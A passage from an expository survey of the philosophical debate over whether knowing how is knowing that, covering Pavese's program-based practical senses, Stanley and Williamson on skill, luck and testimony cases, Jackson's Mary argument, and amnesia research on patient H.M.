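Glick thinks intellectualists could avoid the problem by giving up the link between know-how and unimpeded ability, but it would then be a mystery what the practical mode of presentation contributes to action. His own objection is that the comparison with John and the mirror fails. It is natural to say that John would understand his situation if he thought of the man in the mirror as himself. But Fred cannot wiggle his ears, even though a reliable person has shown him a way in which he could, and nobody would say that he would manage it if he thought about that way a little differently.

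Glick also doubts that practical thoughts explain know-how. A pianist can think of a difficult run of notes as "*these* movements" while her fingers make them, but she can have that thought because she already knows how to play the run. The same device would also make it too easy to turn other things into knowledge of facts. For example, one could claim that knowing George Bush is knowing that he exists, under an "acquaintance-based mode of presentation" open only to people who have met or talked to him. That would merely relabel what everyone already meant by knowing a person.

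In 2011 Stanley suggested a way to do without practical modes of presentation. When a swimming instructor tells a beginner "you could swim like that", "could" means that the beginner could do so after training. Someone who knows how to swim, by contrast, knows how she could swim in her present physical state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample that it credits to Glick. Mary, a skilled swimmer, forgets how she swims, although her body has not changed. She watches a recording of herself from the day before, and someone tells her correctly that this is how she can swim in her present physical state. She now knows the truth that Stanley's account requires, but she would still drown. So intellectualists seem to need practical modes of presentation, and they need a better account of them.

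### Practical senses as programs

Pavese developed her comparison with computer programs into such an account in *Practical Senses* (2015). She starts from the logician Gottlob Frege's notion of a sense, a way of picking something out. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have different senses, although both pick out Venus. Pavese argues that a program is a practical sense, because it picks out a task through steps that a particular system can already carry out.

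Multiplication is one of the examples in Pavese (2020), in *Practical Representation*. For a machine with a built-in instruction to multiply, the program for 6 × 3 has one line. A second machine can add, compare two numbers and move between lines, but has no instruction to multiply. It could use this program:

1. Set the total to 0 and the count to 0.
2. If the count equals 3, stop and give the total.
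3. Add 6 to the total.
4. Add 1 to the count.
5. Go back to line 2.

The total goes from 0 to 6, 12 and 18. The count is then 3, so the machine stops and gives 18. Both programs specify the same task, but each does so using operations its own machine can perform. A third machine that can only add 1 at a time would get stuck at line 3. It would contain a correct description of how to multiply, much as Ryle's stupid player has a correct description of how to play chess. The machine could use the program if someone replaced line 3 with another loop that adds 1 six times.

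Anyone who represents a task practically in this sense has the ability to perform it. This improves on the bare phrase "practical mode of presentation" because it explains what the beginner at the poolside lacks. She can pick out the crawl by pointing at it, but she cannot break it down into movements she can already make and combine. Pavese thinks this account also explains how complex skills grow out of simple ones, as when a pianist who can play certain chords learns to play them in sequence.

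Pavese also offers evidence that human movement depends on representations of this kind. People with ideomotor apraxia, which often follows brain damage, can explain how to brush their teeth but may fail to act it out on request. They are neither paralysed nor weak, and some who cannot pick up a phone when asked will do so when it rings. Their failed movements are not random, and Pavese concludes that their motor system misrepresents the intended task by issuing commands for a different one. This plausibly supports the view that motor commands represent tasks, but it does not yet support the view that someone whose commands are correct knows a truth, since commands are neither true nor false. To get something that can be true, Pavese treats the practical sense as one component of a larger proposition, that doing *this* is a way to brush one's teeth.

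Koethe's worry also applies to the program's most basic operations. The second machine can multiply because it can add, but it adds without following a further program. If people are like this, their complex know-how depends on elementary abilities that do not consist in knowing anything. *The practical mode of presentation revisited* similarly concludes that intellectualists get the order of explanation wrong for basic actions. But it also treats the practical mode of presentation as a well-defined notion that anti-intellectualists must accommodate.

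In *Modeling Practical Thinking*, Mosdell doubts that programs can serve as a general model of practical thought. Mosdell compares Pavese's model to Niels Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom, which explained the wavelengths of light hydrogen emits but distorted the atom's structure. The comparison seems apt for multiplication, where everybody can list the steps, but it is much less clear what the elementary steps of a good conversation would be.

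### The argument from intentional action

Pavese (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that know-how requires more than a practical sense. The tropical swimmer can execute every step of a method for escaping avalanches, but cannot escape one intentionally without knowing what the method is for. Know-how therefore also requires knowing that this method is a way to perform this task.

Intellectualists have built a general argument on cases like this that does not depend on grammar. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that whoever does something intentionally knows how to do it. On many theories of action, a person who acts intentionally also has a plan, which includes a belief about the means. John Gibbons argued in 2001 that acting intentionally requires more than such a belief. Someone who buys a ticket in a fair lottery and wins has not won intentionally, and the same is true of someone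 who defuses a bomb by cutting the right wire by luck. Both people seem to lack knowledge of how to bring the result about. If so, people who act intentionally always have both know-how and factual knowledge of the means. Intellectualists explain this by saying that know-how is at least partly that factual knowledge.

Kieran Setiya challenges the claim about belief with the example of someone whose paralysed hand has recovered without their realising it. They do not believe that they can clench their fist, but they try and succeed. Pavese replies that this person may still have had a fairly high degree of confidence, and that confidence can amount to knowledge. However, this reply would not cover a patient who had hardly any hope of succeeding.

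Even without such exceptions, the argument would not establish Stanley's thesis that know-how is a kind of factual knowledge. It would show only that know-how requires factual knowledge of the means. Glick remarks in another connection that anyone who regrets something believes that it happened, but that this does not make regret a kind of belief. Similarly, know-how might consist mostly of other ingredients, such as the ability to carry out the steps.

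### Skill as a disposition to know

In *Skill*, Stanley and Williamson turn from know-how to the skills of athletes, cooks and interrogators. They propose that being skilled at an activity means being disposed to form knowledge suitable for guiding particular performances of it. Their best example is batting in cricket. The ball may travel at 160 kilometres an hour and change direction both in the air and when it bounces. Expert batsmen therefore begin to predict its path before the bowler releases it, mainly from how the bowler's arm and hand move after the bowler's front foot lands. Novices, skilled players and elite players differ in how well they do this. Stanley and Williamson describe the batsman's skill as a disposition to know where each ball is going, and they hold that this knowledge guides the stroke.

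The proposal offers an answer to Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that experts do not act on reasons, because they respond well to situations that no general rule covers. Dreyfus assumed that a reason has to be a general rule, but it can also be a fact about a particular situation. A good conversationalist may come to know, at a certain moment, that she should stop talking *now*, a fact nobody could have taught her in advance. The proposal also separates skill from strength. If two weightlifters use the same technique and one lifts 100 pounds and the other 150, they differ in ability but not in skill. Skill can still come in degrees, because a person may become disposed to know the relevant facts sooner, or to know more or better ones.

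The view that know-how is knowledge of facts works less well for the execution of a movement. Two violinists may both know exactly where a finger should go and when, yet one may place it more cleanly. Stanley and Williamson suggest that fine motor ability is plausibly also a disposition to know, but it is hard to say what the cleaner player knows that the other does not.

Stanley and Williamson also have to concede that a skill is a disposition that produces knowledge, rather than a piece of knowledge itself. They deny that this disposition is itself a skill at acquiring knowledge, because that would start a regress. So when Weatherson asks how the right fact comes to mind at the right moment, the answer is that the skilled person is disposed that way. Ryle also called skill a disposition, and they agree with him that it shows itself in many different ways. They insist that they remain intellectualists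 because they define the disposition by the knowledge it produces, and because any skilled act applies that knowledge.

### How much is left to dispute

Intellectualists have moved much closer to Ryle's position since 2001. Stanley and Williamson originally denied that know-how requires ability. Pavese and other recent intellectualists hold that know-how and ability go together, except when there are temporary obstacles. Ryle's stupid chess player is not a counterexample to their view, because they count the practical capacity he lacks as part of know-how.

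Intellectualists have also had to loosen the notion of belief. People normally believe what they know, but athletes often seem to have the wrong beliefs about what they do. For example, ball players believe that they follow the ball all the way to the catch, but their eyes jump ahead of it one or more times during its flight. Intellectualists can respond with Robert Stalnaker's account of belief. To believe something, according to Stalnaker, is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. Suppose a player intentionally catches ball after ball by a certain method. She is disposed to act as the method requires, and doing so gets her what she wants. On this account, she therefore believes that the method is a way for her to catch the ball, whatever she would say if asked.

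Stalnaker's account has difficulty with the beginner at the poolside. She wants to stay afloat but is not disposed to move like the swimmer she is watching, so the account seems to imply that she does not believe she could swim that way. Yet she plainly does believe it, since she would repeat it to a friend and might pay for lessons because of it. An intellectualist can say that she has some of the dispositions that belong to this belief and the swimmer has others. But then the difference between them lies in what each is disposed to do, which is where Ryle located it.

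The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, following Stalnaker, that intellectualism about know-how may be best understood as anti-intellectualism about knowledge, belief and the mind in general. That seems right for the versions that require practical capacities and treat belief as a disposition to act. Defenders of these versions and defenders of Ryle could describe Athena's catching in almost the same words. Philosophers who count something as a belief only if the person would acknowledge it still disagree sharply with these versions, because on their view Athena knows how to catch without knowing the relevant fact about her method. For everyone else, the open question is whether know-how must meet the standards for factual knowledge, such as the requirement that a belief not be true only by luck.

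## Ability, luck and instruction as test cases

If know-how is knowledge of facts, it should behave like other knowledge of facts. People should be able to keep it after losing the use of their bodies, luck should be able to undermine it, and people should be able to pass it on by telling others. If know-how is an ability, there is no reason to expect any of this. Philosophers have therefore looked for cases where the two views have different implications, and some have surveyed other people's judgments about such cases.

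### Knowing how without being able

Pat has taught complex ski stunts for twenty years and is known as the best instructor there is. Some of his students have won international medals, but he has never been able to do the stunts himself. Stanley and Williamson mentioned an instructor of this kind in 2001, and Bengson and Moffett later added the details. If Pat knows how to do the stunts, know-how does not require ability and so cannot be an ability. *Knowing How and Being Able* (Barker, 2024) reports that Bengson, Moffett and Jennifer Wright presented the case to 190 people in 2009, and that 81% judged both that Pat knows how to do the stunts and that he is unable to do them.

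This result is hard to interpret because "knows how" is ambiguous. Stanley and Williamson's analysis concerns whether Pat knows how he himself could do the stunts, but the participants may have meant only that he knows how one does them. Bengson and Moffett point out that an employee at the ski lodge might well point to Pat if a newcomer asked who there knows how to do the stunts. But the newcomer wants a teacher, who only needs to know how one does the stunts.

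To show that Pat knows more than that, Bengson and Moffett compare him with Albert, a scientist who studies the mechanics of ski stunts but does not ski. Albert knows which muscles a skier has to contract, so he too knows how one does the stunts. Bengson and Moffett think that only Pat knows how to do them, because only he is in a state that could guide someone in performing them. Barker replies that Albert's knowledge could also guide someone, who might think "contract this muscle now" while skiing. Pat may seem to have something extra because he is good at teaching, or because we suspect that he would come closer than Albert to succeeding if he tried. The second explanation would count against Bengson and Moffett, since it makes know-how depend on being close to having the ability.

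The same ambiguity affects an example from figure skating. A quintuple salchow is a jump with five complete turns, which no skater was known to have landed when Bengson and Moffett discussed it in 2007. In *Knowledge-How*, Berit Brogaard (2012) thinks it is obvious that the Olympic skater Irina Slutskaya still knows how to perform one, because she knows exactly what "one ought to do". But that phrase describes knowing how one does the jump, which a well-informed commentator could also know.

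A harder case for anti-intellectualists is a master pianist who loses both arms in a car accident. She can no longer play, but it would be odd to say that the accident destroyed her knowledge of how to play. Anti-intellectualists answer by distinguishing general ability from circumstantial ability, which also requires the opportunity. A pastry chef who has run out of butter cannot make puff pastry this afternoon, but still has the general ability to make it. Similarly, the pianist may keep her general ability to play and lack only the means to exercise it. Barker supports this by imagining that a miracle restores her hands. She could then play again, which would be inexplicable if she had lost the general ability.

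This answer is plausible for the pianist, but it is unclear how much of a person's body can count as circumstance. If only arthritis stops Pat from doing the stunts, and he knows a way he could do them if he didn't have it, Barker concludes that he has the general ability, even though he has never done one. If anti-intellectualists may set aside any obstacle in this way, they can protect the link between know-how and ability from almost any counterexample, but know-how then implies little about what a person can do.

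Bengson and Moffett also describe Louis, a mathematician who knows a procedure for finding any digit of pi. He cannot find digit number 10<sup>46</sup>, because no human could complete the calculation. Barker replies that Louis has the ability because he can start the calculation, even though he will never finish. This is unconvincing, since someone can be able to start a marathon without being able to run one. Cath (2014), in *Revisionary Intellectualism and Gettier*, gives a better answer by specifying the same circumstances for the knowledge and the ability. Louis knows how to find that digit if he has vastly greater computing powers, and he would be able to find it with those powers. With his actual powers, he can't find it and doesn't know how to.

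Many recent intellectualists accept that anyone who knows how to do something has the general ability to do it, so these cases no longer divide the two sides as they did in 2001. Barker concludes that the debate should instead be about whether ability is enough for know-how.

### Being able without knowing how

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everybody now agrees that ability alone is not sufficient for know-how. In an example Katherine Hawley published in 2003, Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks smoking will do it. Whenever she smokes, she taps on her cigarette packet without noticing. Joe doesn't mind the smoke but can't stand the tapping. Susie therefore annoys Joe every time she tries, yet she does not seem to know how to annoy him.

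An anti-intellectualist can accept this and say that know-how is the ability to do something *intentionally*. Susie intends to annoy Joe and succeeds, but not in the way she has in mind, so she does not annoy him intentionally. Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023), in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, offer the intellectualist explanation that she doesn't know that tapping annoys him. An anti-intellectualist could say instead that she has no control over the result, which fits the case equally well. If Joe became harder to annoy, she would light more cigarettes when she needed to tap louder.

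Someone can also know how to do something but do it unintentionally. Pavese and colleagues cite the example of a philosopher who plans to distract his commentator by knocking over a glass. The plan upsets him so much that his hand shakes uncontrollably and knocks the glass over. He knows how to knock it over, but he does not use that knowledge. So one unintentional success does not show that know-how is missing. It matters whether the person could have done it intentionally. Susie could not, because she was mistaken about what annoys Joe.

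Bengson and Moffett think that even intentional ability is not enough for knowing how. They imagine a skater who is badly mistaken about which edges of her skates to take off from and land on in a salchow. She also has a neurological disorder that makes her move differently from how she thinks she is moving, so that whenever she tries to do a salchow in her mistaken way, she performs a correct one. She can reliably produce a salchow, but she seems not to know how to do one. However, her jump does not follow her plan, much as Joe's annoyance does not follow Susie's, so it is doubtful that she performs the salchow intentionally.

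A case that separates the two views would need someone who fully controls what they do but whose belief about how to do it is not knowledge. Several philosophers have tried to construct such a case using luck.

### Know-how acquired by luck

In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that a belief can be true and well supported without being knowledge, because it may be true only by luck. In one of his examples, Smith has good evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true, but only because Smith himself will get the job and happens to have ten coins in his pocket too.

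If know-how is knowledge of facts, the same kind of luck should destroy it. Stanley and Williamson thought it does, and gave the example of Bob, who learns to fly in a simulator from a malicious impostor. The impostor means to give bad advice but gives good advice out of incompetence, and a device he has installed to scramble the controls happens to leave them working normally. Bob passes the course easily. Stanley and Williamson said there is a good sense in which Bob does not know how to fly, but Ted Poston and others find it natural to say that he does.

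The best-known case against Stanley and Williamson comes from Cath's *Knowing How Without Knowing That*. Charlie wants to change a light bulb but has never seen how one fits into its socket. He looks the job up in *The Idiot's Guide to Everyday Jobs*, whose author deliberately filled it with wrong instructions. In Charlie's copy alone, a computer error at the printers replaced the entry on light bulbs with random text that happens to describe the job correctly. Charlie reads the entry and understands it. Cath thinks that Charlie now knows how to change a light bulb. But Charlie's belief that this is a way to change one is true only by luck, so by the usual standard it is not knowledge. If both verdicts are right, Charlie has know-how without the factual knowledge that intellectualists identify it with.

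Cath supports the first verdict by comparing Charlie with someone who reads the same words in an honestly written book. That reader plainly knows how to change a bulb, and Charlie can do everything with a bulb that the reader can. Stanley and Williamson hold that anyone who can do something intentionally knows how to do it. Charlie can change a bulb intentionally, so they should agree that he knows how.

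In another of Cath's cases, Jodie learns to juggle on Saturday. She sometimes has false memories of learning things, and owns a very reliable device that detects them. On Sunday the device wrongly indicates that her memory of the juggling lesson is false, so she sensibly stops believing that she knows how to juggle, or that the method she remembers would work. She still seems to know how to juggle. An intellectualist could reply that Jodie retains the belief tacitly, since she would use the right method if someone threw her three balls. Cath answers that the method only *seems* right to her, as two lines in an optical illusion can seem unequal to someone who knows that they are equal. This answer is reasonable if a belief is what a person concludes from the evidence, but it will not persuade those who treat belief as a disposition to act.

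Stanley has two replies to the cases about luck. One uses John Hawthorne's example of a teacher who gives each child in a class a note naming a city, with only one note naming Vienna. If the children believe their notes, it seems true that one child knows what the capital of Austria is, although that child was merely lucky. People may therefore ordinarily say that someone knows the answer to a question even when the person got it by luck and the answer is plainly a fact. If so, Charlie's case would not show that know-how is special.

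In his other reply, Stanley grants that Bob can fly a plane intentionally but denies that Bob knows how. He relies on Kieran Setiya's view that someone who defuses a bomb by guessing which wire to cut does so intentionally without knowing how. Cath objects that many philosophers don't count such a lucky success as intentional. The two cases also differ. The person with the bomb thinks only that cutting this wire might work, while Bob has a true belief about how to fly and would succeed on flight after flight.

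By 2014 Cath no longer thought that such cases refute intellectualism. Know-how might be a practical kind of factual knowledge that is compatible with luck, as long as the luck affects only how the person came by the belief. Charlie's luck is of this kind, because he needs no more of it once he has read the page. Luck in carrying out the action is different, as Cath shows with an example adapted from John Gibbons. Harry tries to set off a bomb with a remote control that transmits on the wrong frequency. A satellite intercepts the signal and sends his intended victim a warning, which by chance detonates the bomb. Harry truly believes that pressing the button will work, but he does not know how to detonate the bomb.

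This is a good account of which kinds of luck matter, but it creates a problem for intellectualists. Cath had argued earlier that truths about ways of doing things have no obvious special feature that would let someone know them by luck. Brogaard accepts a similar exception. In her variant of the case, a man repairs a tap using a manual that a parrot produced by dancing on a typewriter, and she concludes that some knowledge requires no justification. Intellectualists can agree, but they must then explain why a state that lacks this familiar mark of factual knowledge is still factual knowledge.

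Experiments have given conflicting results. In *Knowledge-how, Understanding-why and Epistemic Luck*, Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd (2019) analysed answers from 448 people recruited through philosophy blogs and an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In one of their stories, pranksters have left misleading copies of a repair manual on a library shelf, and Charlie happens to pick the only genuine one. In the comparison story, every copy is genuine. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement that Charlie knows how to change a bulb was 5.80 in the lucky story and 4.93 in the other. Average agreement that he had the matching factual knowledge was 5.34 in the lucky story and 5.83 in the other, a difference that was not statistically significant.

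People with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy gave lower ratings for factual knowledge when luck was present (4.40, compared with 5.85 without luck, over this story and a similar one), while the ratings of less trained participants hardly changed. But the philosophers also rated know-how higher when luck was present. Their answers fit Cath's verdict that luck harms factual knowledge but not know-how, though they may just have been applying what they had learned about Gettier. No theory explains why luck should *improve* know-how, so some other difference between the stories probably affected the ratings. The library story also differs from Cath's, because Charlie's book is reliable and he is lucky to have avoided the fakes around it.

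Pavese and colleagues found the opposite effect. In one of their stories, Alvin wants to congratulate whoever got a promotion. He believes that Ed got it and that a certain email address is Ed's. In fact, Susan got the promotion and the address is hers, so his message reaches the right person. Over three stories of this kind, with 478 participants, average agreement that the character knew how to do the task was 39.96 without luck and 3.78 with it, on a scale from −50 to 50. In another story, a desert guide leads lost travellers towards a mirage and happens to find water there. Agreement that she knew how to bring them to water fell from 18.11 without luck to −19.43 with it.

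In one story, a spy has to send a signal at exactly 4 p.m. and trusts a clock that shows the right time only because it stopped exactly a day earlier. This luck made no clear difference to participants' ratings of her know-how. Pavese and colleagues suspected that participants were thinking about what the spy usually knows how to do. When they asked more specifically about her device and the Tuesday in the story, luck lowered the ratings, but only from 46.49 to 31.27.

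These results are compatible with Cath's verdict on the light bulb. Alvin has no method for reaching the next person who gets a promotion, and the guide's method would not find water again, but Charlie could change every bulb in the house. The spy's method of checking a normally reliable clock also works on most days, and her ratings stayed high. So people may deny know-how mainly when someone who gets lucky has no method that would work again. However, participants always rated factual knowledge, then know-how, then intention, all on one page, so their earlier answers may have influenced the later ones.

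### Telling someone how

If Mark tells John that Turin is in northern Italy and John believes him, John normally comes to know it too. But if Mark knows how John could swim and tells him, John does not come to know how to swim just from being told. Poston argued in 2016 that know-how cannot be factual knowledge because people cannot pass it on by telling, as they can with facts.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cath replies that Mark may know only how John could swim after training, whereas John needs to know how he can swim in his present physical state. This reply has the same weakness as Stanley's proposal about the word "could", since the forgetful swimmer had this knowledge too and would still drown. Another reply is that some factual knowledge also cannot be fully passed on by telling. A witness who saw a murder knows what happened in a way that someone who heard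 about it from the prosecutor does not, and the difference matters in court. But the person who heard about the murder does know who did it, while John still cannot swim.

Poston's contrast is also too sharp, because people learn how to do some things by being told. Someone can learn how to change a light bulb by reading correct instructions. Readers can already turn and push things with their hands, so they only need to know what to turn and push, and in what order. John, however, cannot yet carry out the movements that Mark describes. Telling seems to pass on know-how when the listener can already perform the steps. Both Ryle and an intellectualist who thinks that know-how requires a practical grasp of the facts would expect this.

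Experts may also lack some of the steps. *The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins, studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. None succeeded using only published descriptions. Those that built a working laser had all been in personal contact with people who had already built one, though such contact did not guarantee success. Contact with go-betweens who had never built the laser was not enough.

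The builders' failures are good evidence that written descriptions leave out much of what a builder needs to know, but weaker evidence that any of it is impossible to state. The laboratories were competing, and some scientists answered questions without volunteering anything more. The descriptions also left out some ordinary facts that nobody had recognised as important. Collins later described an electrical lead that had to be short. Some builders got it right by copying a working laser before they knew that the lead's length mattered, and once they knew, they could state it in a sentence.

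### Mary and the colour red

The dispute about know-how also affects an argument about consciousness that Frank Jackson published in 1982. Jackson imagines Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees something red for the first time, she seems to learn what it is like to see red, even though she already knew all the physical facts. Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical, and so that physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is false.

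David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary gains abilities and learns no new fact. She can now imagine red, remember what it looked like and recognise it when she sees it again. Reading could not have given her these abilities, just as it will not teach John to swim. This reply, known as the ability hypothesis, lets physicalists agree that Mary's knowledge has grown. Earl Conee objected in 1994 that the abilities do not seem necessary for knowing what it is like to see red. A person with no visual imagination who is staring at a ripe tomato surely knows what it is like at that moment, even though she cannot imagine red.

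Stanley and Williamson raised a different objection, which depends on their view of know-how. People imagine red intentionally, so on this view Mary comes to know how to imagine it when she gains the ability. If know-how is knowledge of facts, she gains factual knowledge, which Lewis and Nemirow had denied.

Cath disputes that Stanley and Williamson's account of know-how is inconsistent with the ability hypothesis. Even if Mary gains factual knowledge, Jackson's argument requires that she learn a fact she did not know in any form before. On their account, she now knows of a certain way that it is a way for her to imagine red. She may already have known this truth in her room, as a statement about her brain, and have lacked only a practical grasp of it. Or it may not have been true until she saw red, because until then she had no way to imagine red. In that case there was no such fact for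 her to know while she was in the room, and it could still be a physical fact about her.

Physicalism is therefore compatible with the claim that know-how is factual knowledge, but the claim makes the ability hypothesis much less appealing. Lewis and Nemirow could simply say that an ability is not a piece of information. A physicalist who accepts Stanley and Williamson's view has to explain how Mary could have known a truth about imagining red without being able to use it. Intellectualists already face the same problem with the beginner at the poolside.

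## Memory systems in the brain

Pat, Charlie and Mary are imaginary, and philosophers disagree about their cases, so some anti-intellectualists have turned to real people who seem to have lost the capacity for one kind of knowledge through brain damage but kept the other. The best known is Henry Molaison, whom scientific papers call H.M.

### Learning without remembering

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner parts of both of H.M.'s temporal lobes, including about half of the hippocampus, to treat severe epilepsy. H.M., who was 27, had far fewer seizures afterwards, but he forgot daily events nearly as fast as they happened. His intelligence did not decline. Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968), in *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome*, report an IQ of 104 shortly before the operation and 118 nine years later, when he scored only 64 on a memory scale. He could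 also hold information in mind while he attended to it. Squire (2009), in *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience*, reports that he kept a three-digit number in mind for 15 minutes by rehearsing it, then forgot the whole episode when his attention moved elsewhere.

The psychologist Brenda Milner gave H.M. a picture of a five-pointed star with a double outline and asked him to draw a line between the two outlines. He could see the star and his hand only in a mirror, which makes some movements appear to go the opposite way. He improved over ten trials and kept the improvement over three days, but at the end he did not remember doing the task before.

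In a 2013 abstract for the scientific association AAAS, Milner recalled that H.M. had learned at a normal rate, but her original report gave no results from healthy people. Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993) reported in *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill* that people with amnesia or Alzheimer's disease learned mirror tracing as well as healthy people did, and kept the skill from one day to the next, although they remembered little of their practice. The patients also did as well as healthy people on a different pattern, so they had learned more than a route around one star. According to Macmillan's *Implicit memory without explicit memory*, H.M. practised on three successive days, and again after one week, 15 days and nearly a year, with seven trials each time. He still had the skill at the last session.

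Other motor tasks gave similar results. Tranel, Damasio and colleagues tested 28 people with amnesia and 66 healthy people on keeping a pointer on a rotating target, and all 28 learned normally. In *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, the philosopher Bzdak (2008) describes H.M. trying to find his way by touch through a maze with ten choice points. He never learned the correct sequence of turns, but over 80 trials he gradually got through the maze faster.

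Researchers thought for some time that motor skills were the only exception to amnesia. In 1980, Neal Cohen and Larry Squire found another, the skill of reading mirror writing. Squire and Wixted (2011) explain in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Human Memory Since H.M.* that amnesic patients acquired this skill at a normal rate and still had it three months later, although they had poor memory for the task and the words. Healthy people became especially quick at reading repeated words, and the patients gained less from the repetition. Cohen and Squire proposed the division between procedural and declarative knowledge, and used Ryle's terms in their paper's title, "dissociation of knowing how and knowing that".

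### Opposite deficits

All these patients could still acquire skills but could no longer remember practising them. Remembering a session may simply demand more of the brain than acquiring the skill. Suppose both tasks draw on one resource, and that remembering takes at least 10 units of it while acquiring the skill takes 5. A patient left with 7 units would acquire the skill and forget the session, as H.M. did. But damage to this resource could never produce the opposite pattern, in which a patient remembers the session but fails to acquire the skill, because anyone with fewer than 5 units also has fewer than 10.

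Researchers therefore look for a second patient or group with the opposite deficit, and call the combined result a double dissociation. Milner and colleagues describe a clear example involving two other capacities. K.M., who had lost the front parts of both frontal lobes, kept sorting cards by a rule that had stopped working. But he made only one mistake when he had to pick out 12 faces from a set of 25 after a 90-second delay. H.M. and two other amnesic patients had little trouble changing rules but did badly with the faces.

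In *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996) looked for a double dissociation between memory systems by comparing amnesic patients with people who had Parkinson's disease, which damages the neostriatum, a structure deep in the brain. Both groups did the weather prediction task. On each trial, participants see one, two or three of four cards, predict sun or rain, and then learn whether they were right. The cards can appear in 14 combinations. In a typical version, described in *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?*, one card goes with rain on 75% of trials and another goes with sun on 75%, while the other two predict the weather correctly on only 57%.

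Even the best prediction is often wrong, so remembering what happened on a particular trial does not help much. *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia*, an earlier study by Knowlton, Squire and Gluck, found that amnesic patients improved on tasks of this kind from 50% correct to about 65%, at the same rate as healthy people. The 1996 study again found that amnesic patients learned normally, although they remembered very little about the training. The patients with Parkinson's disease remembered the training well but failed to learn the task.

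### What a double dissociation leaves open

This result rules out the explanation that one task just needs more of a single resource. A double dissociation shows that each capacity depends on something the other can do without. That may be only a small part of what each capacity needs, and the two may still share other parts. For example, a car with a broken starter motor may have a working radio, and a car with a broken loudspeaker may start normally, even though the starter and radio in each car run on the same battery.

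Some results that look like evidence for two memory stores may require only one. Amnesic patients can sort new dot patterns into a category almost as well as healthy people, but are much worse at recognising patterns they have already seen. Robert Nosofsky and Safa Zaki showed in 1998 that a model with one memory store can produce this difference. In the model, people make both judgments by comparing a pattern with stored examples. The similarity of two patterns is e<sup>−cd</sup>, where *d* is the distance between them and *c* measures how finely the person distinguishes patterns.

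Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an old pattern is at distance 0 from a stored example, a new member of the category is at distance 1, and a non-member is at distance 4. If *c* is 1, their similarities to the example are 1, 0.37 and 0.02. If brain damage lowers *c* to 0.3, they become 1, 0.74 and 0.30. Old patterns are now hard to tell from new members, but members still stand out from non-members. The model gives good reason to think that amnesia could spare coarse judgments even if they don't depend on a separate system. But it does not explain on its own why people with Parkinson's disease have the opposite problem with the weather task.

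It is also risky to infer from patients how healthy people do the same task. Squire recalls that monkeys with lesions like H.M.'s confused researchers for years by learning tasks that H.M. could not. In one task, the animal has to learn which of two objects brings a reward. Monkeys learn this gradually, over hundreds of trials, as a habit that depends on the basal ganglia, which include the neostriatum. Humans tend to memorise the answer, which requires the medial temporal lobe, the region that Scoville removed.

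People can solve the weather task in different ways too. Mark Gluck, Daphna Shohamy and Catherine Myers found in 2002 that many participants began by learning the answers only for cards that appeared alone, and later combined information from several cards. Memorising these four answers seems to rely on declarative memory. *Effect of emotion on hippocampal-dependent associative binding* also says that amnesic patients show no deficit only for about the first 50 trials. The experiments therefore show that people *can* learn the task without the medial temporal lobe, but not that healthy people usually do. *Asking the right questions* warns against inferring one from the other, and adds that such comparisons assume that the two systems do not normally interact.

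The Parkinson's deficit may also involve more than habit. In *Advanced Parkinson's disease effect on goal-directed and habitual processes*, 16 patients and 20 healthy people learned which way to move a joystick in response to each of three patterns. The patients were slower both before their first correct response, when people are mostly trying things out deliberately, and afterwards, when responses start to become habitual. Only the second deficit was worse in people with more severe disease, which supports a link between the neostriatum and habit.

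### The argument against intellectualism

These findings are the evidence for the argument from brain systems that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Its premises are:

1. The procedural system is distinct from the declarative system.
2. Know-how for bodily movements lies wholly in the procedural system.
3. All knowledge of facts lies wholly in the declarative system.

Storing know-how and factual knowledge separately in the brain does not prove that some know-how requires no knowledge of facts, because something in one store could still depend on something in the other. H.M. matters to the argument because he seems to show that know-how can grow when factual knowledge does not.

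Bzdak argues that H.M. had know-how without knowing the fact that Stanley and Williamson's analysis requires. H.M. learned how to keep a pointer on a rotating target, but on a new day he would not agree that the method he used was a way for him to do it. Bzdak rejects the reply that H.M. believed this fact tacitly, because H.M. had lost all memory of the task, not just the ability to describe it. That reason is convincing if believing something means being ready to acknowledge it. But an intellectualist who accepts Stalnaker's account of belief can credit H.M. with the belief, because he moved in a way that worked when he wanted to follow the target.

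Bzdak also overstates the contrast between what H.M. could and could not learn. He lists the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which rings are moved between pegs, among the skills H.M. acquired, but Yaoda Xu and Suzanne Corkin reported in 2001 that H.M. could not learn it. H.M. could also learn some facts. Milner and colleagues report that he could draw an accurate floor plan of a house he had moved into after the operation, and that he knew President Kennedy had been assassinated. Skotko and colleagues (2004) concluded that he could learn new facts, at least temporarily, when he could connect them to something he had known before 1953. None of this explains how he learned mirror drawing, since he did not remember the sessions at all, but it makes him a weaker example of someone who can learn skills but not facts.

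Premise 1 is well supported if it means only that some learning survives damage that destroys most memory for facts and events. It is misleading if it implies that the brain has exactly two memory systems, since non-declarative memory includes several kinds of memory. Reber (2013) observes that neuroscientists can precisely define declarative memory as whatever the medial temporal lobe does and call everything else non-declarative, but that this definition reveals little about how the systems work.

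Such a definition also makes premise 3 harder to defend. H.M. recognised people who had become famous before his operation at least as well as healthy people of his age did. The tissue he lost therefore could not have been where those facts were finally stored, even if he had needed it to learn them. Defenders of premise 3 can say that the declarative system includes the outer layer of the brain, where old memories seem to end up, but then they need another way to decide what belongs to the system. They often appeal to whether people can state what they know, which raises a separate dispute about what experts can report.

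### What H.M. had to be told

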